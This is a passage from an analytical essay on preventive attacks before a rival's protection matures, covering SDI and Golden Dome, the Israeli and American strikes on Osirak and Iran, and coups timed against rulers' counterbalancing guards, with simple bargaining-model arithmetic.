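Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, were more pessimistic. They concluded that first-strike stability generally erodes when either superpower deploys a nationwide missile defense in competition with the other's offensive forces. A thin defense might be safe if it could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a smaller country but could not blunt a superpower's retaliation. They thought the first deployment planned under SDI exceeded that level. The two reports are compatible, since a safe route to a defended world may exist even if two rivals who are each trying to get ahead are unlikely to follow it.

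Kent and Thaler also thought that any such transition would depend on both sides keeping effective bombers, because a shield against ballistic missiles does not stop aircraft. If 150 bomber weapons survive the first strike in the example, along with the 300 missile warheads, an attacker whose shield stops 250 of the warheads suffers 200 hits instead of 50, and striking first no longer looks bearable.

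These calculations assume that leaders weigh the consequences fairly carefully. Another RAND analyst, Davis (1989), suggested in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that a first strike might instead come from desperation. If he is right, a small change in the ratio matters less than whether frightened people believe war is unavoidable. The exact size of the window is then hard to know, though a partial shield could still strengthen that belief.

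### Could the window be closed?

Supporters of SDI had several replies. *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, recommended defending American missiles before American cities. Missile silos are easier to protect, and an attacker who cannot destroy them gains little by going first. This is a good reply, but it works best for interceptors that can only protect the silos beside them, because a rival can see that they will never shield a city from retaliation. (Some proposals for AI-era weapons that can only defend rely on the same property.) Interceptors in orbit can protect both silos and cities, and they alarmed Moscow the most.

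Mutual deployment is a stronger reply than it may sound. Suppose both sides have shields that stop 250 warheads, and the victim uses its shield to protect its missiles. Only 750 of the attacker's warheads then arrive. If each destroys as much as before, the victim keeps 475 warheads instead of 300. The attacker's shield stops 250 of those, so the attacker suffers 225 hits, compared with 750 if it had waited. Striking first therefore reduces the hits it suffers to 30 percent of what they would be if it waited, the same as with no shields, and this holds for equal shields of any size. The attacker could reduce the hits to 50 only if both shields stopped about 833 warheads, and by then it would suffer only 167 if it waited. Under these assumptions, the dangerous window comes from unequal shields. The result requires the victim's shield to survive the attack, which was Nitze's first test.

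Equality is hard to arrange, however. The Heritage Foundation's *A Timetable for Deploying A Strategic Defense* expressed hope that Moscow would agree to a negotiated transition, and called for American weapons to be able to penetrate Soviet defenses throughout it. Each side can have that ability only if the other's shield lets some weapons through, and a government that insists on it while improving its own shield is asking for an advantage.

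The side without a shield can also act alone. Suppose its 300 surviving warheads travel with 1,200 decoys that the shield can't tell apart from them. A shield that stops 250 of the 1,500 objects will hit about 50 real warheads, so 250 get through. The unshielded side could instead put another 250 warheads on submarines that the first strike can't reach, and 300 would get through. Either method closes the window by defeating the shield, so countermeasures cheap enough to make the transition safe would also prevent the defended world it was meant to reach.

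This is roughly what Soviet scientists told their government in the 1980s, and SDI never advanced far enough to prove them wrong. The United States spent more than $60 billion on the program by the end of the century without getting an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media. The George H. W. Bush administration proposed spending $31 billion over five years to develop a first version. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explained in *Strategic Defenses* that even this version would have offered only limited protection against a large Soviet attack.

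The Soviet Union therefore never faced a half-built shield, so its restraint is little evidence of what a government facing one would do. It had decades of warning and cheap ways to respond, and a huge arsenal was aimed at it, so a preventive attack made no sense. The expectation of a shield did help prevent an agreement at Reykjavik, but that effect was temporary. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a treaty on medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed that treaty in December.

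### Golden Dome

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small defense against countries like North Korea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield closer to Reagan's idea, against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It was soon named Golden Dome. That May he promised to finish it in three years for $175 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

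The schedule has since slipped and the aim has narrowed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, now puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September 2026 that the priority was to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The first stage will mostly connect existing systems, and the second will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will start in 2027. The Pentagon is aiming for a first working capability in the summer of 2028 and the whole system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

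Funding is a more immediate problem. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but for fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that may never pass. Senate appropriators have proposed $9.4 billion in regular funds instead. Guetlein warned in August that the uncertainty was putting the program at risk.

CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein objects that outsiders do not know his design, though the Pentagon has also refused to brief CBO on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the system CBO assumed instead. Its largest part is a $743 billion fleet of 7,800 satellites that could stop about ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. It takes so many because satellites circle the earth,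 and only a few are within reach of a launch at any moment. That comes to about $74 billion for each missile stopped, far more than any missile costs to build. Unless Guetlein's new technology cuts the cost enormously, the space layer fails Nitze's second test by a wide margin.

A full attack by Russia or China would overwhelm even this system, and CBO called the strategic consequences of building it "unclear". The consequences probably differ between the two countries. Russia has too many warheads for a shield of this size to stop its retaliation. China has far fewer, and if an American first strike destroyed most of them, the shield might be able to intercept the rest. The first stage looks much like the thin defense that Kent and Thaler thought might be safe, but Chinese planners have to prepare for what the United States could have in 2035.

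Some American analysts want to go further. *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (Peters, 2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer works with three large nuclear powers, because any two of them could combine to gain a first-strike advantage over the third. It calls for more offensive options as well as more missile defense. This may be a reasonable response to the problem, but Reagan warned about the same pairing of offense and defense, and Russia and China would have Andropov's reason to fear it.

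They already describe Golden Dome in his terms. In May 2025, Russia and China called the project deeply destabilizing in a joint statement, and China's foreign ministry later urged the United States to abandon it. In August 2026, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the project included offensive strike capabilities, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Gatilov Doubts the Defensive Character of the "Golden Dome"* (2026). Both countries have also been acting as the decoy argument predicts. Russia has developed weapons meant to evade missile defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and China is rapidly enlarging its arsenal. Both efforts predate Golden Dome, but the project gives both governments a reason to continue.

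On November 19, 2026, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps to limit nuclear arsenals, but also that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to expect formal negotiations. He adds in Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026) that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing.

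## Attacks on nuclear sites before they became too well protected: Iraq and Iran

Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear programs that they expected to become harder to destroy. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981. In 2025 and 2026, after Israel had warned for more than a decade that time was running out, both countries bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

Once a country has nuclear weapons, it can deter attack by threatening to retaliate, as the Soviet Union did. Until then, a country that wants them against the will of stronger rivals has to protect its factories by hiding them, spreading them out or digging them into mountains. A rival's last good chance to attack can therefore pass years before the first bomb exists.

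### Osirak before the fuel

In the late 1970s France began building a research reactor called Osirak for Iraq, at the Tuwaitha complex about ten miles from Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on the reactor and wrecked it.

Israel attacked Osirak before it started operating because bombing a running reactor could spread the radioactive material that builds up inside it over the surrounding area. The Israeli government announced after the raid that it had expected the reactor to start operating in July or September, and that no Israeli government could have bombed it after that because of the danger to the people of Baghdad. Starting the reactor would have made an attack much harder to justify, though no harder to carry out. This protection would have arrived within weeks, and in Fearon's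 model such sudden shifts make bargains fail.

It is less clear that Osirak was about to give Iraq a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France could have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid set off a covert nuclear weapons program where none had existed. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a weapon.

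After the raid, Saddam Hussein increased both the number of scientists and the amount of money committed to Tuwaitha tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The article cites the raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. Iraq's program ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to war with an American-led coalition and then to inspections.

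The raid did not make Saddam give up on nuclear weapons, and the program it provoked was much harder for outsiders to see than a French reactor. Defenders of the raid can argue that without it he might have had plutonium when he invaded Kuwait. Nobody can rule that out, since he might have started a weapons program later even if the raid had never happened.

### The zone of immunity

Iran learned from Osirak. It enriched uranium in centrifuges instead of relying on one reactor. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. Iran put its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, partly underground and built a smaller one, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

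In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, predicted in a CNN interview that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's nuclear program (quoted in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*). Iran was entering what he called a zone of immunity by adding spare capacity and spreading it over more sites, some of them hidden. In a July interview with TIME (2012), he described the zone as the point after which "no practical surgical operation" could take away Iran's nuclear capability, leaving Iran free to decide at leisure when to build a weapon.

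Fordow mattered most. In a February 2012 speech that the journalist Yaakov Katz reported in *Barak*, the minister warned that the newly activated plant lay close to 100 meters under the mountain. More centrifuges would make the problem worse, because any that survived could produce bomb material faster. So would better air defenses. Iran had ordered S-300 anti-aircraft missiles from Russia in 2007, and although Russia suspended the sale in 2010, it might still deliver them. (It did so in 2016.)

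Israel had less time than the United States to attack Iran's nuclear sites before they became too well protected, because its bombs were smaller. The heaviest penetrating bombs it was known to have weighed about 5,000 pounds. The United States had the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed for buried targets, and the B-2 stealth bombers needed to carry it. Barak told TIME that the Americans had "more time and more capabilities", which changed their perspective.

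This difference strained the alliance even though both governments opposed an Iranian bomb. If Israel waited for sanctions and diplomacy to work, it would lose the ability to act alone and depend on an American promise to attack later. President Barack Obama said in March 2012 that his policy was to prevent an Iranian bomb rather than contain one, but he could not bind his successors, which created a commitment problem between the allies. According to Israel National News, Barak told a parliamentary committee that Israel was ultimately responsible for decisions about its own security.

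An Israeli attack might also draw the United States into a war at a time it had not chosen. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes deep concern in Washington in 2011 and 2012 that Israel would start a regional war. This concern gave Israel some leverage, because the Americans had to take its deadline seriously even though their own was years away.

### Why Israel waited in 2012

In *Will Israel Attack Iran* (2012), the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman reported Barak's three conditions for an attack. Israel had to be able to cause a major delay to Iran's nuclear program and withstand the counterattack; it had to have open or tacit support, particularly from America; and it had to have exhausted the alternatives.

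Israel could not satisfy all three. In recordings broadcast on Israeli television in 2015, Barak said that the military chief had not judged the forces ready in 2010, that two ministers had backed away from an attack in 2011, and that the timing in 2012 had clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. New sanctions, including a European ban on Iranian oil, also gave Israel a reason to wait. In September 2012 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu effectively moved the deadline to 2013 by setting a red line at a certain stock of medium-enriched uranium. Iran stayed below that line by turning some of the uranium into reactor fuel.

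The most explicit closing-window argument in this history did not lead to an attack when the window was supposed to close, possibly because the window closed gradually, which left more room for bargaining. Barak told TIME that entering the zone was "not a binary situation". Israel's bombs were also too small, so an attack may have looked like a bad option whatever the deadline, as it had to American planners in 1950.

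Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stopped enriching uranium at Fordow in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement's main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years, and Netanyahu argued that Iran would then be stronger and free to build a nuclear weapon. But President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

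Sabotage also gave Iran a reason to dig deeper. After a fire at a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, probably caused by sabotage, Iran's nuclear chief announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain" nearby. Construction at the site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, began that year, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

### The attacks of June 2025

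In 2024 Israel destroyed many of the air defenses that were supposed to help make Iran's nuclear sites too well protected to attack. After an Iranian missile and drone attack in April, Israel hit the radar of an S-300 battery near Isfahan. After a second Iranian missile attack, Israel struck air defenses across the country on October 26, and Israeli and American officials believed that Iran had no working S-300s left. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was meant to retaliate for any attack on Iran, also lost most of its leaders that autumn.

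On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites in Iran and killing commanders and nuclear scientists. Israel called the attack preemptive, but it was preventive, because Israel had not shown that Iran was about to strike. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel argued that Iran was closer to having one than that report suggested and could build one quickly once it decided to.

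Israeli aircraft could fly over much of Iran almost freely, but their bombs could not reliably destroy Fordow. The United States joined the attack on June 22. Its B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s on Fordow and Natanz, the bomb's first use in combat, according to Ellie Cook's Newsweek article *What a US nuclear strike on Iran's Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (2026). A submarine fired cruise missiles at the Isfahan nuclear complex, where Iran stored much of its enriched uranium.

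The attack on Fordow depended on the plant's ventilation shafts. The GBU-57 reportedly penetrates about 60 meters, while Fordow's halls lie perhaps 80 or 90 meters down. According to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the bombers aimed at two of the shafts. The first bomb at each removed a concrete cap, and the others fell down the open shaft. Lerner (2026), in *Why Last Year's Bunker-Buster Success May Not Be Repeated At Pickaxe*, points out that ventilation can also run through bent or horizontal passages. The depth at which a site entered Barak's zone of immunity therefore depended on its design. The United States could still reach Fordow in 2025 partly because Iran had built it with straight shafts and American analysts had found them.

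### What the bombs destroyed

Trump declared that the main enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, describes how estimates of the setback to Iran's nuclear program then diverged. Three days later, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put it at a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it was years and Trump said decades, and a week later the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years.

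Part of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the physical damage extensive and in many cases catastrophic, and rebuilding the whole program would take years. Making a few bombs would take much less time if Iran had kept its uranium and some working centrifuges.

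Iran had roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has been unable to check what happened to this uranium because Iran suspended access to the bombed sites. In August 2026 experts thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were enriched further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

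A raid may win only a few years of the prize, whereas in the earlier model whoever wins a fight keeps it for good. The value of a raid therefore depends on how long the setback lasts. With an annual discount factor δ, a delay of D years is worth (1 − δ^D)/(1 − δ) years of the prize today. When δ is 0.9, a two-year delay is worth 1.9 years, a five-year delay about 4.1, and permanent control 10.

The attacker can strike again, but each attack has a cost. If an attack costs one year's worth of the prize and has to be repeated every two years, the total cost is 5.3 years' worth, more than half the value of permanent control. If it has to be repeated every year, the attacks cost as much as permanent control is worth. These illustrative figures help explain why CSIS, according to Croucher, considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

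### The second war and a deeper mountain

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei at the start of a much longer war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. On March 9, Trump defended the war partly by pointing to nuclear work at another site "protected by granite", as quoted in Fox News' *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*.

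A June memorandum was meant to end the fighting. Its draft terms required Iran, at minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium in exchange for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments have not reached a final nuclear agreement, and Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain. In July he promised to hit it "pretty soon, and very heavily", but apparently did not, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

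The halls there, which no inspector has entered, may be 100 meters or more below the surface, under granite. Israeli intelligence officials reportedly told their American counterparts that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* could neither confirm nor refute this, and judged the site was probably not yet ready for enrichment.

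Pickaxe Mountain is protected partly by how little attackers know about it. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, argues that an attack would require proof of nuclear activity, fresh stocks of American bunker-busting bombs, and plans accurate to within meters. Attackers could collapse the entrances or cut off power and air without reaching the halls, but Iran could start digging back in soon afterwards. A nuclear weapon might wreck the tunnels, but no design could burrow deep enough to contain the blast, and Trump has ruled out using one.

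Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that a Pentagon agency has hurried to test munitions that may penetrate deeper than the GBU-57. If they work, Pickaxe could leave the zone of immunity until Iran digs deeper again.

In November the IAEA also raised concerns about an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran had disclosed in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day Israel attacked. The agency does not know the facility's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The IAEA has also observed regular traffic at the nearby tunnels where it believes Iran keeps enriched uranium.

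### Closing window, new opportunity or politics?

An attack driven by a closing window should come shortly before the target becomes safe. Israel's raid on Osirak fits well, since it came weeks before Israel expected the reactor to start. But it also came three weeks before an election that Prime Minister Menachem Begin might have lost, and his opponents accused him of ordering it for votes. The cabinet had approved a strike in principle in October 1980, well before the campaign, so the election probably affected the date more than the decision. The election was also a deadline in its own right, because Begin expected to lose power before the reactor came into use and feared that a Labor government would not carry out the raid.

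The June 2025 attack fits the closing-window explanation less well. Fordow had been operating for more than thirteen years, and Israel had let Barak's deadline pass without attacking. But Iran had since become weaker. Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, just after the strikes on Iran's air defenses and the killing of Hezbollah's leader. Two of Barak's conditions had also become easier to meet, because Israel had more reason to think it could withstand retaliation and Trump was more willing to help than Obama had been.

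Israel's new advantage might not last, since Iran was likely to replace its air defenses and build more missiles. That gave Israel a second reason to attack soon, besides the shrinking time before Iran could build a bomb. The two motives are hard to separate when both favor attacking at the same time. But Israel wanted to attack because Iran was getting closer to a bomb, and the new opportunity explains why it did so in 2025 rather than 2012.

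Politics probably mattered as well. Netanyahu was on trial for corruption, and the day before the attack his government had survived an attempt to dissolve parliament. In the United States, by contrast, Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republican losses in the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Trump nonetheless said he would do it again because "long term, it's the only answer".

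The decision not to strike Pickaxe is the hardest fact to explain if the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 simply because its nuclear sites would soon be too well protected. Pickaxe was the site most clearly becoming immune to attack, and Trump cited work protected by granite as a reason for the war. Yet the two countries attacked more accessible sites and did not strike Pickaxe in 2025 or 2026. They may have thought it was already too deep, or too empty to justify using their best bombs.

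### Did the attacks stop the defense from maturing?

The strikes on Iran destroyed much of what its defenses were supposed to protect. Nobody has shown publicly that Iran has resumed enrichment, and it has not tested a bomb. For a government that feared an Iranian weapon within months, even a delay of a year or two has value.

The attacks' effect on fortification is harder to establish. Iran was building deep sites before anyone bombed it, so the attacks did not prompt it to start. Analysts of satellite images also disagreed about whether Iran sped up construction at the Pickaxe site in the first months after the 2025 strikes. CSIS concluded that it had, and that it had added a security wall. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw work continuing much as before the war, with no expansion or acceleration.

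The evidence from 2026 is stronger. CSIS found a clear surge in construction, with Iran hardening the entrances and paving the internal roads. Iran has also been digging at a new site near Behjatabad, between Natanz and Isfahan, since December 2025. But Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks it could be a missile base, so the site may be unrelated to uranium.

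Attacks probably work best against a program that depends on a few imported facilities. In 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build, and Syria did not replace it. Iran, by contrast, makes its own centrifuges and has thousands of trained people. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, stresses that scientists' practical experience survives the loss of a laboratory. This would also limit what a state could achieve by sabotaging a rival's AI project. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes from past cases that strikes can halt a program temporarily, but can also drive an advanced one underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

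A deal to dilute or remove the uranium would make the depth of the tunnels matter less, because Iran would have to start enriching again almost from the beginning. But Iran refuses to send the material abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The attacks have also made a wider deal harder to reach. Israel struck in June 2025, two days before a scheduled round of American talks with Iran, so Iranian leaders have reason to doubt that concessions would keep them safe. If they gave up the uranium and opened the tunnels, they might still be attacked, and they would have less left to bargain with.

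## Coups launched before a ruler's protection is complete

A ruler's own army is often the greatest danger to him. Soldiers can reach the palace and the radio station within an hour, and nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Many rulers therefore build a second armed force to protect them from the army.

The ruler is the holder here, the officers are the challengers, and they are competing for an office they cannot share. Once the second force works, the officers may have lost their last good chance to remove him. They also worry about their budgets, their careers and sometimes their lives, since a ruler who no longer depends on the army can neglect it. Both concerns give them a reason to act while the second force is still recruiting.

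### How a second force protects a ruler

Political scientists call this strategy counterbalancing. The ruler creates armed forces that compete with the military, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia, and keeps them outside the military chain of command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin told Hamilton College that these forces also need access to the places plotters try to capture.

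The second force can protect the ruler even if it could not defeat the army. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make their victory look certain before anybody resists. A few hundred armed men who fight back for a day can make that victory look doubtful.

A ruler's guard has a good reason to fight a coup, because of a commitment problem. Plotters can promise that the guard will keep its pay and weapons, but once in power the plotters will want to disband a force that exists to stop people like them. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) compared this explanation with the simpler one that commanders of separate forces rarely meet and so struggle to plan a coup together. She studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance by some soldiers mattered more than difficulty coordinating.

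Resistance can also turn a coup into a civil war. This happened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, although a coup there two years earlier had been bloodless. De Bruin finds that such escalation is more likely where an armed counterweight exists.

### What happens after a ruler creates a new force

De Bruin's evidence comes from a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 (*Mapping coercive institutions*, 2021). She built it from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). The dataset records who supervised each force, how it was staffed and equipped, and where it was deployed, so she could identify the forces capable of resisting a coup.

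She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but not less common. As the racing argument predicts, an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

A hypothetical example shows why a ruler might accept that danger. Suppose he faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power this way is 2 percent. Building a guard doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, before the guard offers any protection, so his risk that year is 4 percent. After that, the chance of an attempt returns to 4 percent and only a quarter of attempts succeed, so his risk falls to 1 percent a year. By the end of the third year, the lower risk has offset the dangerous first year, and he remains safer every year after that.

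The danger also depends on the kind of force. New militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but De Bruin found no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards or militarized police. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the argument, because a presidential guard is the force most obviously meant to stop a coup. Officers may resent a militia more because it competes with the army for the job of defending the country. It is also possible that guards provoke some coups but too few rulers created one in these years for the effect to show up.

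Other scholars have doubts about the benefits of counterbalancing. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, wanted to know how her results on coup success would change if counterbalancing were measured differently. His own research had left him unimpressed with the strategy's ability to prevent coups. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that in the Middle East and North Africa, the best defense depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers. De Bruin limits her own claims to countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States.

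### Ghana, 1966

Kwame Nkrumah led Ghana to independence in 1957 and later made it a one-party state. After attempts on his life in 1962 and 1964, he enlarged the President's Own Guard Regiment with Soviet help and took it out of the army's control. The guard was growing and well equipped, while the rest of the army lacked new boots, uniforms and serviceable weapons. By 1966 only 40 percent of the army's vehicles were roadworthy, according to *The first Ghana coup, 1966*.

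On February 24, 1966, while Nkrumah was visiting China, army units occupied key points in Accra and attacked about 200 of his guards at Flagstaff House, his fortified palace. Many of the guards surrendered, according to Keesing's Record of World Events' *Initial Measures of New Regime* (1966). The plotters chose General Joseph Ankrah, whom Nkrumah had forced to retire the year before, to lead the new government.

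Ankrah accused Nkrumah of illegally creating a "private army" as a "counterpoise" to the armed forces, according to Africa Report (1966). The journalist Ruth First concluded that the army had struck largely to protect itself from the guard. Dowse, a political scientist, also thought the plotters feared that Nkrumah might come to favor the guard over regular units. He doubted that poor equipment was their main motive, because Ghana's soldiers were not badly paid or equipped by the standards of other African armies. If he is right, the officers worried mainly about how Nkrumah would treat them once he no longer needed them.

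The plotters also had other grievances. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka, who led the coup, complained that Nkrumah wanted to send the army to fight the white minority government in Rhodesia. Major Akwasi Afrifa, another leading plotter, objected most to the forced retirement of senior officers, according to EAUMF's *Dr. Kwame Nkrumah overthrown as President of the Republic of Ghana*. Nkrumah blamed foreign powers, and Graphic Online's *Ghana’s interrupted revolution, legacy of 1966 Coup* argues that declassified records give reason to reexamine the idea that the coup was purely domestic.

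The officers gave their reasons only after the coup, when they needed to justify it, and citing an illegal private army was a convenient way to do so. But Nkrumah was retiring the army's leaders while building a guard to replace the army, so the retirements and the guard were parts of the same threat. His trip to China probably determined the date of the coup. The guard was already large enough to frighten the army but still small enough for the army to overpower, which made waiting for a later trip look riskier.

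### Taking power in steps too small to punish

The officers threatened by Nkrumah's guard could see it growing. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Milan Svolik explains why a ruler might prefer to be less conspicuous. In his model, a dictator shares power with a ruling coalition of allies whose support he needs. The dictator can use his position to take more power at their expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup.

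Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, from established ones, in which he has gathered too much power for them to do so. Once a coup is so unlikely to succeed that the allies would not attempt one even if they caught him taking more power, the dictatorship is established and his control is locked in, at least against them.

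As a simplified example, suppose a ruler's allies would lose as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one. Their threat of a coup is then credible only if it has a better than even chance of success. The chance starts at 70 percent and falls by five points each time the ruler promotes a loyalist or takes over another agency. After four such steps it is 50 percent, so the threat is no longer credible and the ruler is established.

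If the allies could tell where each step was leading, they would rebel early. But a promotion may be a power grab or simply a reward for good work, and a coup is too dangerous to launch on a weak suspicion. If the ruler takes four steps and the allies have a 30 percent chance of recognizing each one as a power grab, he has a 24 percent chance of completing them all unnoticed. If he instead takes eight steps of half the size, each with a 10 percent chance of being recognized, his chance rises to 43 percent. Smaller steps help him as long as halving the size of a step cuts the chance that the allies recognize it by about half or more.

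In the first section's bargaining model, a slow shift in power could be peaceful because the holder could compensate the challenger for each year's loss. In Svolik's model, the ruler does not compensate his allies, and they do not rebel because they do not know what they are losing.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that parties and legislatures can help a dictator and his allies share power, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Once they lose that ability, a legislature may still meet and follow its procedures but be unable to restrain him.

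### Moving against officers when they are weak

Many rulers purge rivals openly. Saddam Hussein usually announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty and executed them in front of their colleagues. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) argues that secrecy cannot explain such cases, and that rulers purge openly when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond.

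Her model has two periods. A coup today would succeed with probability p₁. By the next period the officers' chance will have changed to p₂ for reasons outside the ruler's control, such as an economic crisis that costs him support. A purge of size c reduces that later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers tolerate the purge if waiting leaves them no worse off than a coup today, which requires

p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁.

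The largest purge they will accept is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1. If their chance is 0.2 today and would otherwise recover to 0.5, the ruler can choose c = 1.5, which holds their later chance at 0.2. They have no better option than to wait, even though the purge prevents the recovery they were waiting for.

If the officers have a 0.5 chance of a successful coup today and expect it to fall to 0.2, they attack immediately, even if the ruler leaves them alone. The ruler in Sudduth's model cannot pay them to wait, but Sudduth notes that a payment would not prevent a coup if the expected fall were large and fast enough. An army expects such a fall when it sees a rival force nearing completion.

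Sudduth tested her argument on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted a dismissal as a purge only if it seemed intended to protect the ruler, and found at least one purge in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or one year in ten. She expected leaders who had just taken power in a coup to be unusually safe, because the coup had shown everyone how many armed men supported them. For about three years, such leaders did face a lower risk of losing office to another coup, and for about six years they were more likely to purge officers. Leaders who came to power in other ways faced their highest risk at the start and purged least then.

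She also compared each leader's estimated risk of being ousted in a coup with the usual level in his country. Her results imply that when this risk falls by one percentage point, the odds that he purges the highest-ranking officers, rather than only junior ones or none, rise by about 10 percent.

A ruler who mistimes a move against his army chief can be overthrown, as Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was in October 1999. Sharif dismissed the chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

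Her measure depends on news reports and on judgments about why an officer lost his job, and it leaves out ten countries, including North Korea, for lack of information. A purge can also be a mistake even if it does not provoke a coup. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals*, find that dismissing members of the elite lowers a ruler's chances of survival, while moving them between posts makes it harder for them to organize against him.

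### Sierra Leone, 1971

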